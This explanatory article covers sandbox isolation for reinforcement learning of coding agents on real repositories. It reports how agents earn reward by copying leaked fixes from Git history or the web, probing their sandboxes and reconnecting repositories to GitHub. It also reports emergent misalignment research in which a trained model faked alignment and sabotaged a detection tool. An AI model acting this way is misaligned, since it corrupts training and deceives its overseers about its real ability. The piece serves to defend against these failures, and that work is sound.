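# Sandbox isolation for reinforcement learning on real code repositories

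## How a repository training task works and what the agent must not reach

Sandbox isolation means running a coding agent in a closed environment that holds the code and tools it needs for a task and nothing from which it could copy the answer. A coding agent is a language model connected to a command line. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm updates the model to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. Researchers call the model the *policy* because it chooses the next action, and they call one complete attempt, from first command to score, a *rollout*.

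Many tasks are old bugs in open-source software. The people who fixed each bug also wrote tests for it, so a machine can score new attempts. But the fix may have been public for years, and an agent that finds and copies it scores as well as one that works it out. Copying the fix is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

### From a merged bug fix to a reward

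The task format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from bug reports and fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub. A user reports a bug in an *issue*, and a developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept the 2,294 tasks that installed and ran and in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

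SWE-bench evaluates finished models, but training sets are built the same way, and *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a model report, describes current practice. Each task starts from the *base commit*, the version of the repository before the fix. (A commit is a saved version in Git, the program that records a project's history.) The agent receives the issue text as its prompt. The developers split the merged change into edits to ordinary source files, which form the *reference fix* (also known as the gold patch), and edits to test files, which supply the *hidden tests*. The agent does not see these tests, which determine its reward.

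In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long, the average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average reference fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files. Isolation therefore has to keep that short fix out of a very large repository.

Some hidden tests are *fail-to-pass*, meaning they fail at the base commit and should pass once the bug is fixed. The rest are *pass-to-pass*. They already pass and must keep passing, which catches a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code blocks in documentation. The issue is a request for the tool to accept whole directories, including subdirectories. Two fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour, and 47 pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works.

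*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extended the format to seven programming languages, classifies tests by running a project's full test suite three times: on the base commit, then with the test changes added, then with both the test changes and the fix. The last two runs differ only in the fix, so a test whose result changes between them is affected by it. *Sage-A1.5* also checks the task as a whole by running the grader with the reference fix applied, which it should accept, and with no change, which it should reject.

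Liu and colleagues run each rollout in its own container, with a limit of 100 turns and 90 minutes. The agent has two tools, a shell and a text editor. It reads the code, runs the tests it can see, edits the source and submits.

Code called the *grader* then runs the hidden tests and turns their result into a reward. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists the steps: prepare the image, apply the agent's patch, run the tests, decide whether the patch resolves the issue, and write the report. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes how a parser makes this decision by reading the test log, extracting each test's status and comparing it with the expected change. Any process that can write to the log can therefore alter the decision.

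In *Arctic-SWE* the basic reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test appears in the output and passes, and 0 otherwise. Training compares eight rollouts on the same task. Each rollout's *advantage*, which determines whether its actions become more or less likely, is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. If two succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent got its patch, so a copied fix that passes the tests gets the same advantage as one the agent worked out itself. On a task too hard for the agent to solve without copying, copied fixes may be the only rollouts with a positive advantage.

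### Why the image contains the answer

A *sandbox* is any isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. SWE-bench uses Docker containers. In Docker's terms, an *image* is a stored, read-only filesystem, and a *container* is a running instance of one. Docker builds an image by running a list of instructions, each of which adds a layer of files on top of the last. Each new container then gets its own thin writable layer on top. Hundreds of rollouts can therefore start from the same image, and an agent's changes disappear with its container. Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they don't include their own operating-system kernel, but this weakens their isolation. Microsoft's *What is Docker?* states that ordinary Windows containers share a kernel with the host machine and with each other, and that running each one in a small virtual machine isolates it better. By default,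 a Docker container can also reach outside networks through the host's connection.

Epoch AI, a research institute that released smaller versions of the SWE-bench images, published the build script for one task from Django, a Python web framework. The script downloads the project's entire repository from GitHub, resets the files to the base commit, deletes the link back to GitHub and installs the project. The download includes the *future history*, meaning the commits, branches and tags that date from after the base commit. The reset restores every source file to its state before the fix but doesn't delete this history. In the Django image, stored history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes that the script added.

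Epoch AI warned that a model could in some circumstances reach those later commits, but thought it unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time. By September 2025, agents had used future commits to cheat, according to LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025).

Only some public images have been cleaned since then. Liu and colleagues found no future history in the current images of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the image-building code for the multilingual edition cleaned the Python projects but left the fix in the others. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found the fix in the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark in the same format. Most of the training collections that Liu and colleagues used are also uncleaned, with a main branch that typically runs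 thousands of commits past the base commit. Anyone who trains on public images should assume they contain the fix until a check shows otherwise.

An agent can find the fix without trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent working on bluemonday, a Go package that strips dangerous markup from web pages. The bug description suggested a regression, so the agent searched the project's history for the issue number and opened the commit it found, which contained the maintainers' exact change. A human developer would have done the same. The problem is that the image was built with the fix still in its history, and instructing the agent to behave well does not remove it.

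Besides history, a build can leave behind installers and package caches, which LogicStar found in the SWE-bench images and removed to save space. A cache or installed package weakens isolation if it contains a later release of the project under repair.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what a defender protects, how someone could reach it, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) wrote one in *Avalon-M1* for a training run across 147 environments. They assume that the policy will use anything the environment lets it do, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and over enough rollouts the policy tends to use any open route. Their agents have a root shell and can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the tools that a check would run, so the authors trust nothing inside it. They keep reference answers on a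 separate server, add hidden tests only at grading time, and put the network rules where no command in the sandbox can change them.

The table sets the things worth protecting against the routes to them. A dash means that the route seldom matters for that item.

| Protected | History | Leftover files | Network | Feedback text | Process privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fix | Commits, branches and tags from after the base commit | Caches; newer installed copies of the project | The merged pull request; later releases on public package servers | Error messages or metadata that quote the answer | Access to files set aside for the grader |
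| Hidden tests | The commit with the fix usually carries them too | Test files left from the build or mounted too early | The project's current test suite | Names and individual results of hidden tests | Access to the tests while they run |
| Grader | – | Scoring scripts in readable places | – | Error traces that expose the scoring method | Replacement of the test runner or the tools it calls |
| Reward record | – | A result file that the agent can write in advance | An open path to the service that stores results | – | Changes to the grader's output |
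| Host and other sandboxes | – | Passwords or internal addresses in the image | Internal services; the cloud provider's metadata service; outside sites | Internal names in error messages | Excess rights; flaws in a shared kernel |

When Zarov and colleagues audited their environments, the most widespread fault they found was leakage of the reference answer. It affected 60 environments, most often through messages meant to help the agent try again. A newcomer would probably leave out the column for this feedback text.

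The columns are also not independent, so each row is about as strong as its weakest cell. After the same team cleaned the history of one task collection, some agents fetched the fix from GitHub instead.

### A valid reward and the safety of outside systems

Isolation has two purposes. The first is to keep the reward valid, so that a score of 1 means the agent worked out a fix. The second is to protect everything outside the sandbox, including the host machine, neighbouring rollouts, the company's internal services and other people's websites.

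Cleaning the history, deleting leftover copies, holding back the hidden tests and trimming the feedback protect the training signal but do almost nothing to protect anything outside the sandbox. An agent that reads the fix in a local commit corrupts the training signal but harms nobody outside. Keeping credentials out of the image and separating the sandbox from the host's kernel mainly protect what is outside. Limiting process privileges serves both purposes, because excess privileges that threaten the host can also let an agent tamper with the grader.

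Network restrictions also serve both purposes, but each purpose calls for different rules. Access to a package registry, a public server of published software versions such as Python's PyPI, seems harmless to outside systems, but it may let the agent download a release that contains the fix. Blocking only GitHub and the registries cuts off those sources of the fix but leaves open the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine can get information about itself and often credentials. Liu and colleagues test for this gap by having every sandbox try to connect to the metadata addresses at startup and failing the rollout if any of them responds.

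Cursor, a maker of coding tools, uses a fresh single-commit history and a network closed by default to keep its benchmark scores accurate. The company notes that this strictness is specific to tests built from old public repositories. On a private codebase with no published fix, a developer could relax the controls that hide the answer but would have to keep those that protect outside systems. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform in 25 environments, for example by trying to stop the program that runs their commands. These attempts ended the agents' own sessions, and the team found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

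A habit that an agent learns by pursuing reward can become a safety problem after training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, put models in a sealed container, where many of them searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the source and found nothing. Gui points out that the same commands on a developer's workstation would reach the home directory, other repositories and credentials.

An agent can be rewarded for a wrong patch even in a perfectly sealed sandbox. In the doccmd task, a patch passed all 49 tests even though it hard-coded two file extensions from the issue's example and ignored the user's own settings. Isolation can establish that an agent wrote its patch without the published one, but good tests are still needed to determine whether the patch is right.

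### Fixes that the model remembers

An agent may be able to reproduce the reference fix without finding it in a file or over the network. Language models are trained on public code before reinforcement learning begins, and that code may well include a fix that maintainers merged years ago. A sandbox can't prevent this because it only controls what the agent can read during a rollout.

In one of Gui's traces, a model working on a video decoder in the FFmpeg project recalled in its reasoning that the project had later fixed this code, and tried to download the newer version. The closed network blocked the download, and the model then worked out a fix from the source it had. It is hard to tell how far its memory guided that work. Gui does not count recall as cheating, because the knowledge is in the model when the run begins. That seems a fair judgement of the agent's conduct, but recall is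 still a problem for the reward. A remembered fix scores 1, so the update strengthens remembering, which is little use on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Zarov and colleagues list the model's own memory among the channels that leaked. In a betting task on past cricket matches, their agents won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied they would win 57.5%. The gap is consistent with the agents remembering match results, but it does not prove that they did. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. Those models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in both periods, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

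To avoid tasks the model has already seen in training, developers can use issues that postdate its training data, as Jimenez and colleagues proposed, or repositories that were never public, which Cursor prefers for its own tests. New issues are only useful for a short time, because each new model trains on more recent code and may have seen them.

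## What training does with an answer left in reach

When a fix is left in the sandbox, a few rollouts come across it and score 1, and the update makes the search that found it more likely next time. This harm happens during training, whereas a fix that the model remembers was in its weights before reinforcement learning began.

### How copying spreads through a group

Suppose that, in the earlier group of eight rollouts, the two successes copied the merged fix from the repository's history and the six failures were honest attempts at a repair. Each copy then has an advantage of +0.75 and each honest attempt has −0.25. The training algorithm applies a rollout's advantage to every token the model produced in it, as described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model family from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The model therefore becomes more likely to list the later commits, open the right one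 and reproduce its changes.

How strongly training reinforces copying depends on how many rollouts copy the answer. If *k* of the eight copy and the rest fail, each copying rollout has an advantage of 1 − *k*/8, and their total advantage is *k*(1 − *k*/8). The total is 0.875 when one rollout copies, 1.5 when two do, 2 when four do, 0.875 when seven do, and zero when all eight do. Copying should therefore start slowly, spread fastest when about half the rollouts do it, and level off only when nearly all do.

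A low initial rate of copying gives little protection. If 5% of rollouts copy the answer, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one copy (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). On a bug that no rollout in the group can fix, a single copy gets an advantage of +0.875, the largest possible in a group of eight.

As copying spreads, a real fix earns a smaller advantage. A rollout that fixes the bug while the other seven fail also gets +0.875. If two of those seven copy the answer instead, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the real fix gets +0.625, the same as each copy. Once seven rollouts copy the answer, an eighth that attempts a repair and fails gets −0.875, so the update strongly discourages the behaviour the developers wanted.

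In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw this displacement on an arithmetic puzzle that a model could pass by solving it or by altering the puzzle's files. They also scored whether the arithmetic was correct, but did not use that score in training. As cheating rose, some models stopped improving on that score, and others shifted from correct solutions to cheating.

Removing the reward from a copied answer keeps training from reinforcing it, but this works only if the grader detects the copy. The grader in *MiMo-V2.6* sets the reward of a confirmed copy to zero before computing the group mean. In the first example, all eight rewards become zero and the group produces no update, which is the right outcome because no attempt fixed the bug.

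### Growth in real training runs

Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on images that still contained the repositories' future commits. The share of rollouts that used a Git command reaching past the base commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, and was 39% over the whole run. Mean reward was 0.30 higher with this behaviour, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

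These figures count commands, and a developer may list a project's whole history for innocent reasons, so 99% is not the share of copied fixes. But innocent browsing would not grow twentyfold in 190 steps or earn extra reward.

When the same team left a sandbox open during evaluation, Qwen3.5-9B exploited it much less often than the larger Qwen3.8-27B. But a model of the smaller size reached 99% once training rewarded the search, so a developer who had run only the evaluation might have wrongly decided that the leak didn't matter for a small model.

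Over one weekend, a training run of Laguna M.1, a model from the AI company Poolside, rose 20% on SWE-bench Pro to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they suspected reward hacking at once because no other benchmark showed the jump. They traced it to the benchmark's images, which contained repository history from after the tasks' starting points. The jump shows how quickly a policy in training can start to exploit a leak, but not where it learned to do so, since the leak they found was in the test tasks.

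Even after the images were cleaned, Adams and colleagues reviewed more rollouts and found agents looking for the project on GitHub and then elsewhere on the web. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes new forms of reward hacking late in training, including attempts to reconnect the repository to GitHub. A policy that has earned reward by retrieving fixes from one source may try others when it loses access to the first.

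A leak therefore does more harm in training than in testing. Liu and colleagues point out that a stricter sandbox can correct an inflated test score, but a policy that has learned to retrieve fixes has to be retrained.

### What a score gap can prove

Most published evidence about copying comes from tests of finished models. Cursor had a model audit 731 rollouts on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the full record of the agent's work, but not whether the patch passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful rollouts. Across all 731 rollouts, the agent found the merged change or the fixed file on the public web in 57% and took the fix from the repository's history in 9%.

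Sometimes the agent found signs in the environment that a fix already existed. One task, from another benchmark, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for JSON data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the image, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

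Cursor then compared scores in a standard setup with scores under its strict history and network controls. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The gaps on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, were smaller:

| Model and effort setting | Standard (%) | Strict (%) | Gap (points) |
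|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Jain concludes that newer, more capable models hack far more than older ones. The Claude rows fit that conclusion, but the GPT rows don't, as Jain acknowledges. GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same setting. Attempts also rose when Cursor's prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

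Each gap can be larger or smaller than the number of passes that came from copying. Apart from chance, it equals those passes, minus the ones the agent would have earned anyway, plus the passes it lost because isolation removed something it legitimately needed.

The audit by Liu and colleagues shows how far the first two terms can differ. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on 60 trials from SWE-bench Pro. It passed 30 (50%) in a sealed sandbox and 39 (65%) in an open one. The gap is only nine passes, but the agent exploited the open sandbox in 19 of the 39. It found the reference fix in the history in 17, fetched source code over the network in 7, and read the hidden tests in 13, with more than one of these in some rollouts. If its unaided ability was the same in both conditions, it could have fixed about ten of those 19 bugs by itself. With only 60 trials, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about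 9 points if the trials were independent, so the recorded commands are much better evidence of copying than the scores are.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch on a larger scale. They ran three open models with the network on and off, in containers already cleaned of future history, and had a panel of three models judge every rollout. On SWE-bench Multilingual, turning the network off lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's score by 12.6 points, but the share of its rollouts that passed with the help of an exploit fell from 63.9% to 18.6%. The model could therefore solve most of the tasks it had exploited without copying the answer.

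Scores can also fall offline with no change in copying. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original, longer tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points lower offline, while its share of exploited passes stayed at 7.7%. Something else caused that drop, perhaps chance or the loss of a useful resource. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests contact outside websites and so fail offline whatever the agent submits. Those nine alone could lower the offline score by 1.8 points, since the benchmark has 500 tasks.

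Composer's 20.7-point gap on SWE-bench Pro is far too big to blame on a few broken tests, and it proves that the standard score depended on something the strict setup removed. Opus 4.6's 0.3-point gap doesn't show whether the model copied. It may not have, or it may have copied only fixes it could have written itself, and only the record of its commands could settle which.

Figures such as 63% are best read as estimates with a margin of several points, because they rely on the judgements of a panel of models. When Ludwig and colleagues compared the panel with human reviewers, the two agreed on 87.8% of judgements about whether an agent had attempted an exploit and 82.3% about whether it had succeeded. The panel was also made up of the same three models whose rollouts it assessed.

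### Whether leaky training created the habit

Agents keep searching for an answer even when there is none to find. With the network off and the history cleaned, Ludwig and colleagues detected attempts in 58.7% to 91.0% of rollouts on SWE-bench Multilingual. Some of these attempts are recall, which they count as an exploit when the agent writes code from a fix it remembers.

Gui excludes recall and still finds that nearly every model searched for the answer at some point. The study uses 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, a collection of compiler tools. Gui chose tasks on which repeated attempts gave very uneven rewards, a sign that they were near the limit of what models can do. Each of eight models tried each task three times in the sealed container, which held no future history and allowed no changes to files. The searches were concentrated on the harder tasks, and no model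 searched on two of the easier ones.

One model working on a bug in Linux's network code reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that benchmarks often clone a repository at the base commit, and that the fix might still be in storage. It checked the repository's stored data, the network and the rest of the disk, found nothing, and went back to its own plan.

Gui argues that this is a shortcut learned in training environments that leak the answer. Gui did not train any of the models, so could not show this directly. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one on leaky images and the other on clean ones, and compare how often each searches in a sealed sandbox.

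Other work supports parts of the claim. The run from 5% to 99% shows that a leak can produce the habit, but not that the habit survives once the leak is gone. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* comes closer to showing that. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of coding environments that could be cheated. In environments the models had never seen, both attempted reward hacking much more often than before training. The habit carried over unevenly. Often a model tried the first trick it thought of and then stopped, whereas the models in Gui's traces kept searching one hiding place after another.

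Models may also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning. Developers often begin by fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's successful attempts, and they usually keep every attempt that passed the tests, including any that cheated. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples they kept contained cheating. Only two of eight models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. After it, other models began cheating within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating in more than 96% of its final test answers. These were small models on a toy task, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned to cheat. But a team that fine-tunes on successful rollouts from uncleaned repositories runs the same risk, even if its own reinforcement learning is clean.

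MiMo-V2.6-Flash fits Gui's explanation poorly. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the developers screened their training environments with agents that looked for ways to cheat, and that they detected reward hacking in fewer than 2% of rollouts throughout the final training run. The model still searched in Gui's sealed container. It may have acquired the habit earlier, or the monitoring may have missed it. Gui cites a Vals.ai post, *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. If that is true of the tasks used in training, the screening missed many leaks and the case no longer counts against the explanation.

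The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline. It did almost nothing suspicious in the sealed container, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Cursor's audit found that the same model retrieved most of its successful fixes. The two setups differed in tasks, prompts and, most importantly, whether the network was open, so a model that does little suspicious in one sandbox may still retrieve answers in another.

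Instructions also make a large difference. Ludwig and colleagues added a prompt telling agents to build their own solution from the repository provided, and attempts to find an existing fix on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 75.3% with that prompt and an open network, almost the same as its 75.1% with the ordinary prompt and no network. Much of the searching therefore comes from agents that haven't been told not to search. Programmers routinely look for existing fixes, and a model could have learned this from their writing without being trained on tasks that left the answer within reach.

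But an instruction that works in a test may stop working during training. Yudelson and Ivanov added an emphatic ban on reward hacking partway through a run. The hacking rate dropped but soon climbed back, because the reward for hacking was still there. Adams and colleagues saw only a partial reduction when they forbade copying in the prompt given to their hack-prone model.

Gui's explanation is plausible for some of the models but hasn't been proven for any of them. A developer can clean up both a leaky environment and a contaminated set of example rollouts without knowing which source matters most.

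### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that reward hacking can affect a model's behavior beyond how it writes code. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, and according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When asked to help with code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. The researchers had not trained it to do these other things. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming work.

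The most surprising result was that prompts permitting reward hacking during training greatly reduced other kinds of misbehaviour, while prompts strictly forbidding it increased them. Anthropic calls the permissive prompts *inoculation prompts*. The proposed explanation is that a model comes to treat cheating as part of a generally bad character only when it cheats against instructions.

Attempts to reproduce the finding on open models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four models. They told the models about the possible cheats either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented documents. Most runs with prompts produced reward hacking, as did the documents for two of the four models. Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.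 The worst run with documents alone averaged 12.8% across six tests, nearly all of it from one test, Frame Colleague, on which it scored 65%. For two of the models, reading the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov did not tell their two models about cheats in advance, but both learned to cheat anyway. They scored about zero on the same six tests, apart from occasional failures on one test that Kimi K2.5 had also failed before training. Forbidding the cheating did not produce wider misbehaviour either. Immunity does not explain these results, since ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples can make both models broadly misaligned. One suggestion is that describing the cheats beforehand gives the model a concept of itself as a cheater. The evidence is against this being the full explanation, since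 Anthropic got its result with prompts as well as documents, and Yudelson and Ivanov accept that their training may have been too weak.

It is also unclear whether giving a model permission to hack prevents wider misalignment. A reader commenting on the post by Golechha, Black and Bloom noted that permission gave the highest average misbehaviour in their runs, the reverse of Anthropic's result, though the rates were low and the error bars wide. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the benefit of permission without a prompt by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

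The cheats in these experiments mostly make a failing program appear to pass, for instance by ending the test run early or hard-coding the expected answers. Copying a maintainer's published fix is milder, and none of the experiments isolated its effect. The damage that a leaky repository does to the reward is well documented. The wider danger is a reasonable concern, but its size has not been measured.

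Anthropic says it uses inoculation prompts in training Claude as a backstop for reward hacking that it fails to detect. These prompts can't replace isolation, because telling the model it may copy an answer doesn't change the reward for copying it.

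## Removing the fix from version-control history

Git history is the first route to close, because every ordinary clone contains it and an agent can read it without network access. A developer can also close this route more completely than any other, because the fix is stored as a definite set of objects that a few commands can delete.

### How Git stores commits

Git stores a project as *objects*, each named by a hash of its contents. Gui describes the four types. A *blob* holds the contents of one file. A *tree* lists the name and hash of each file and subdirectory in a directory. A *commit* records the state of the whole project by pointing to a single tree, and stores an author, a message and its parents' hashes. A *tag* object labels a commit with a name and a message.

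Git stores the reference fix as complete, corrected files, called blobs, and computes a patch only on request, by comparing a commit's tree with its parent's. An agent that finds one of those blobs has the fix even if the commit is missing, so a clean-up has to delete the blobs as well as the commits.

Each commit links only to its parents, so Git can follow the history from the fix back to the base commit, but not from the base commit forward to the fix. Git can still find the fix through a *ref*, a named pointer to a commit. Branches and tags are refs, and so are remote-tracking branches, which record where the server's branches pointed at the last contact. A special pointer called HEAD marks the current commit, usually by naming a branch. Git also keeps a *reflog*, a list of the commits that HEAD and each branch pointed to in the past.

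An object is *reachable* if Git can get to it by following links from a ref, and *unreachable* otherwise. Checking out an old commit rewrites the working files and moves HEAD. A hard reset also moves the current branch. Neither deletes any objects, and deleting a branch only makes some of them unreachable. LogicStar wanted smaller images, so it ruled out cloning each project's latest state and checking out the right commit, because checkout doesn't delete the objects from later commits.

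Git deletes objects during *garbage collection*, which `git gc` runs, and its defaults are meant to let people recover lost work. According to the Git manual, it keeps everything that a branch, tag, remote-tracking branch or reflog entry refers to, along with the files in the index (Git's list of what the next commit will contain) and the backup refs that one history-rewriting tool leaves behind. It also keeps unreachable objects less than two weeks old. Reflog entries last 90 days by default, and *Git* (2023), a guide to clearing out undone commits, gives 30 days as the usual wait before they disappear. An image builder usually cleans up minutes after cloning, when a plain `git gc` deletes none of the future history.

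A build script cannot simply delete the file that holds the fix, because that file may also hold other objects. Git stores some objects as separate files but compresses others together into *packfiles*, and a fresh clone of a large project arrives as a packfile.

### The cleaning procedure

Liu and colleagues clean each container in five steps while preparing it. The commands below carry out those steps, where `BASE` is the hash of the base commit.

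```
# 1. Detach HEAD at the base commit
git checkout --detach "$BASE"

# 2. Delete every ref
git for-each-ref --format='%(refname)' |
  xargs -r -n 1 git update-ref --no-deref -d

# 3. Remove every remote
git remote | xargs -r -n 1 git remote remove

# 4. Expire the whole reflog
git reflog expire --expire=now --all

# 5. Delete the objects that are now unreachable
git gc --prune=now
```

Detaching HEAD makes it point directly at the base commit instead of at a branch. Without this step, the next command could delete the branch that HEAD depends on, and the final prune could then delete the base commit along with the fix. Detaching alone removes nothing, because the branches and tags still lead to the later commits.

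Git stores refs as separate files and as lines in a single packed file, and `git update-ref -d` removes both. A script that only empties the `.git/refs` directory misses the packed refs. Once all the refs are gone, no branch or tag leads to the fix, but the repository still stores its remote's URL. If the sandbox has network access, one fetch can restore the whole history.

Removing the remotes deletes their addresses from the clone. However, HEAD's reflog still lists the commit that was newest when the clone was made, and pruning can't delete that commit or its ancestors while the entry exists. Atlassian's tutorial *git prune* shows an example where the command deletes nothing because the reflog still refers to a commit that seems abandoned.

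`git reflog expire` removes the reflog entries that point to the fix. The fix is then unreachable but still on disk, where a command that reads the object store directly can recover it. `git gc --prune=now` deletes it without waiting for the default two-week grace period.

A few temporary pointers are stored outside the ordinary refs, such as ORIG_HEAD, which records the commit before a reset, and FETCH_HEAD, which records the result of the latest fetch. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a similar clean-up at Superconductor, a company that provides a shared workspace for programmers and coding agents. That clean-up also deletes these pointers, which is a sensible step to add before the prune.

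Deleting every ref also removes the tags on old releases, which some build tools read to work out a version number. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a report on training software-engineering agents, describes a strict policy that removes all tags anyway. A developer who needs the old tags can keep any whose commit is the base commit or one of its ancestors. Filtering tags by date is less safe, because a maintainer may have written the fix on a side branch before the base commit.

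### What survives each step

Suppose the base commit, A, contains a bug, its child, B, fixes it, and the maintainers put a release tag on B. The builder clones the project while B is the newest commit, then resets the main branch to A. The working files now contain the bug, but B is still in the repository.

| After this step | Tag on B | Reflog entry for B | Commit B | Commit A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
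| Clone and reset to A | Present | Present | Reachable from the tag and the remote-tracking branch | Held by the main branch |
| Detach HEAD | Present | Present | Reachable as before | Held by HEAD as well |
| Delete every ref | Gone | Present | Held only by the reflog | Held by HEAD |
| Remove remotes | Gone | Present | Held only by the reflog | Held by HEAD |
| Expire the reflog | Gone | Gone | Unreachable but still on disk | Held by HEAD |
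| Prune | Gone | Gone | Deleted | Held by HEAD |

Expiring the reflog and pruning don't remove the fix if even one ref still leads to it. If the script deletes the branches but leaves the tag, for example, B stays reachable. A tag on a release from a year later also preserves the fix, because each commit links back to its parents. Adams and colleagues found this fault in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the clean-up had removed the other branches but left tags that could lead to the solution.

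### Three designs for a clean repository

Most teams that describe their clean-up delete the commits after the base commit and keep the base commit and everything before it. *MiMo-V2.6* does this for every task, and Superconductor does it for its benchmark. The agent can still use `git log` to read how the code developed and `git blame` to see which commit last changed a line. The base commit keeps its original hash, so patch capture, which extracts the agent's changes by comparing its files with the base commit, still works. Liu and colleagues take the reference fix from the dataset's record rather than from Git, so deleting the fix from the repository doesn't affect grading.

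If an agent commits its own work, HEAD moves and a comparison with HEAD shows no changes. The program that captures the patch should therefore record the base commit's hash before the rollout and compare against that.

Cursor uses a fresh repository instead. As Jain describes it, the setup deletes the `.git` directory before the agent starts, creates a new repository with the current files as its only commit, and restores the original history at scoring time. This removes earlier history as well as later history, which matters when an old commit contains the answer. The drawback is that `git log` has only one entry and `git blame` attributes every line to that commit.

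The new commit also has a new hash, so a grader that looks up the original base commit will fail until the old history is restored. That history should be copied in from outside the sandbox, and only after the agent's last process has ended, so that the agent can't access the fix. An ordinary `git add` in the new repository skips files that the project tracks even though its ignore rules match them, and the agent's edits to those files are then missing from the captured patch. Making a parentless commit from the base commit's existing tree with `git commit-tree`, and then running the pruning procedure around it, keeps these files tracked.

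A shallow clone downloads only a limited number of commits. It is safe if the download starts at the base commit, which `git fetch --depth 1 --no-tags` can request by its hash. The more common `git clone --depth` counts back from the tip of a branch, so a clone deep enough to include an old base commit also includes the fix. Git ignores the depth limit when `git clone` copies from an ordinary local path, so a team that builds from a local mirror may get the whole history without noticing. A shallow clone also keeps its remote, which the builder still has to remove, along with the temporary pointers.

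| Design | Leakage | `log` and `blame` | Patch capture and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune to the base commit | Removes later commits; leaves a fix that is already in earlier history | Full history up to the base commit | Both work, and the base commit keeps its hash |
| Fresh single commit | Removes earlier and later commits | One entry for everything | Capture works against the new commit; some graders need the old history back |
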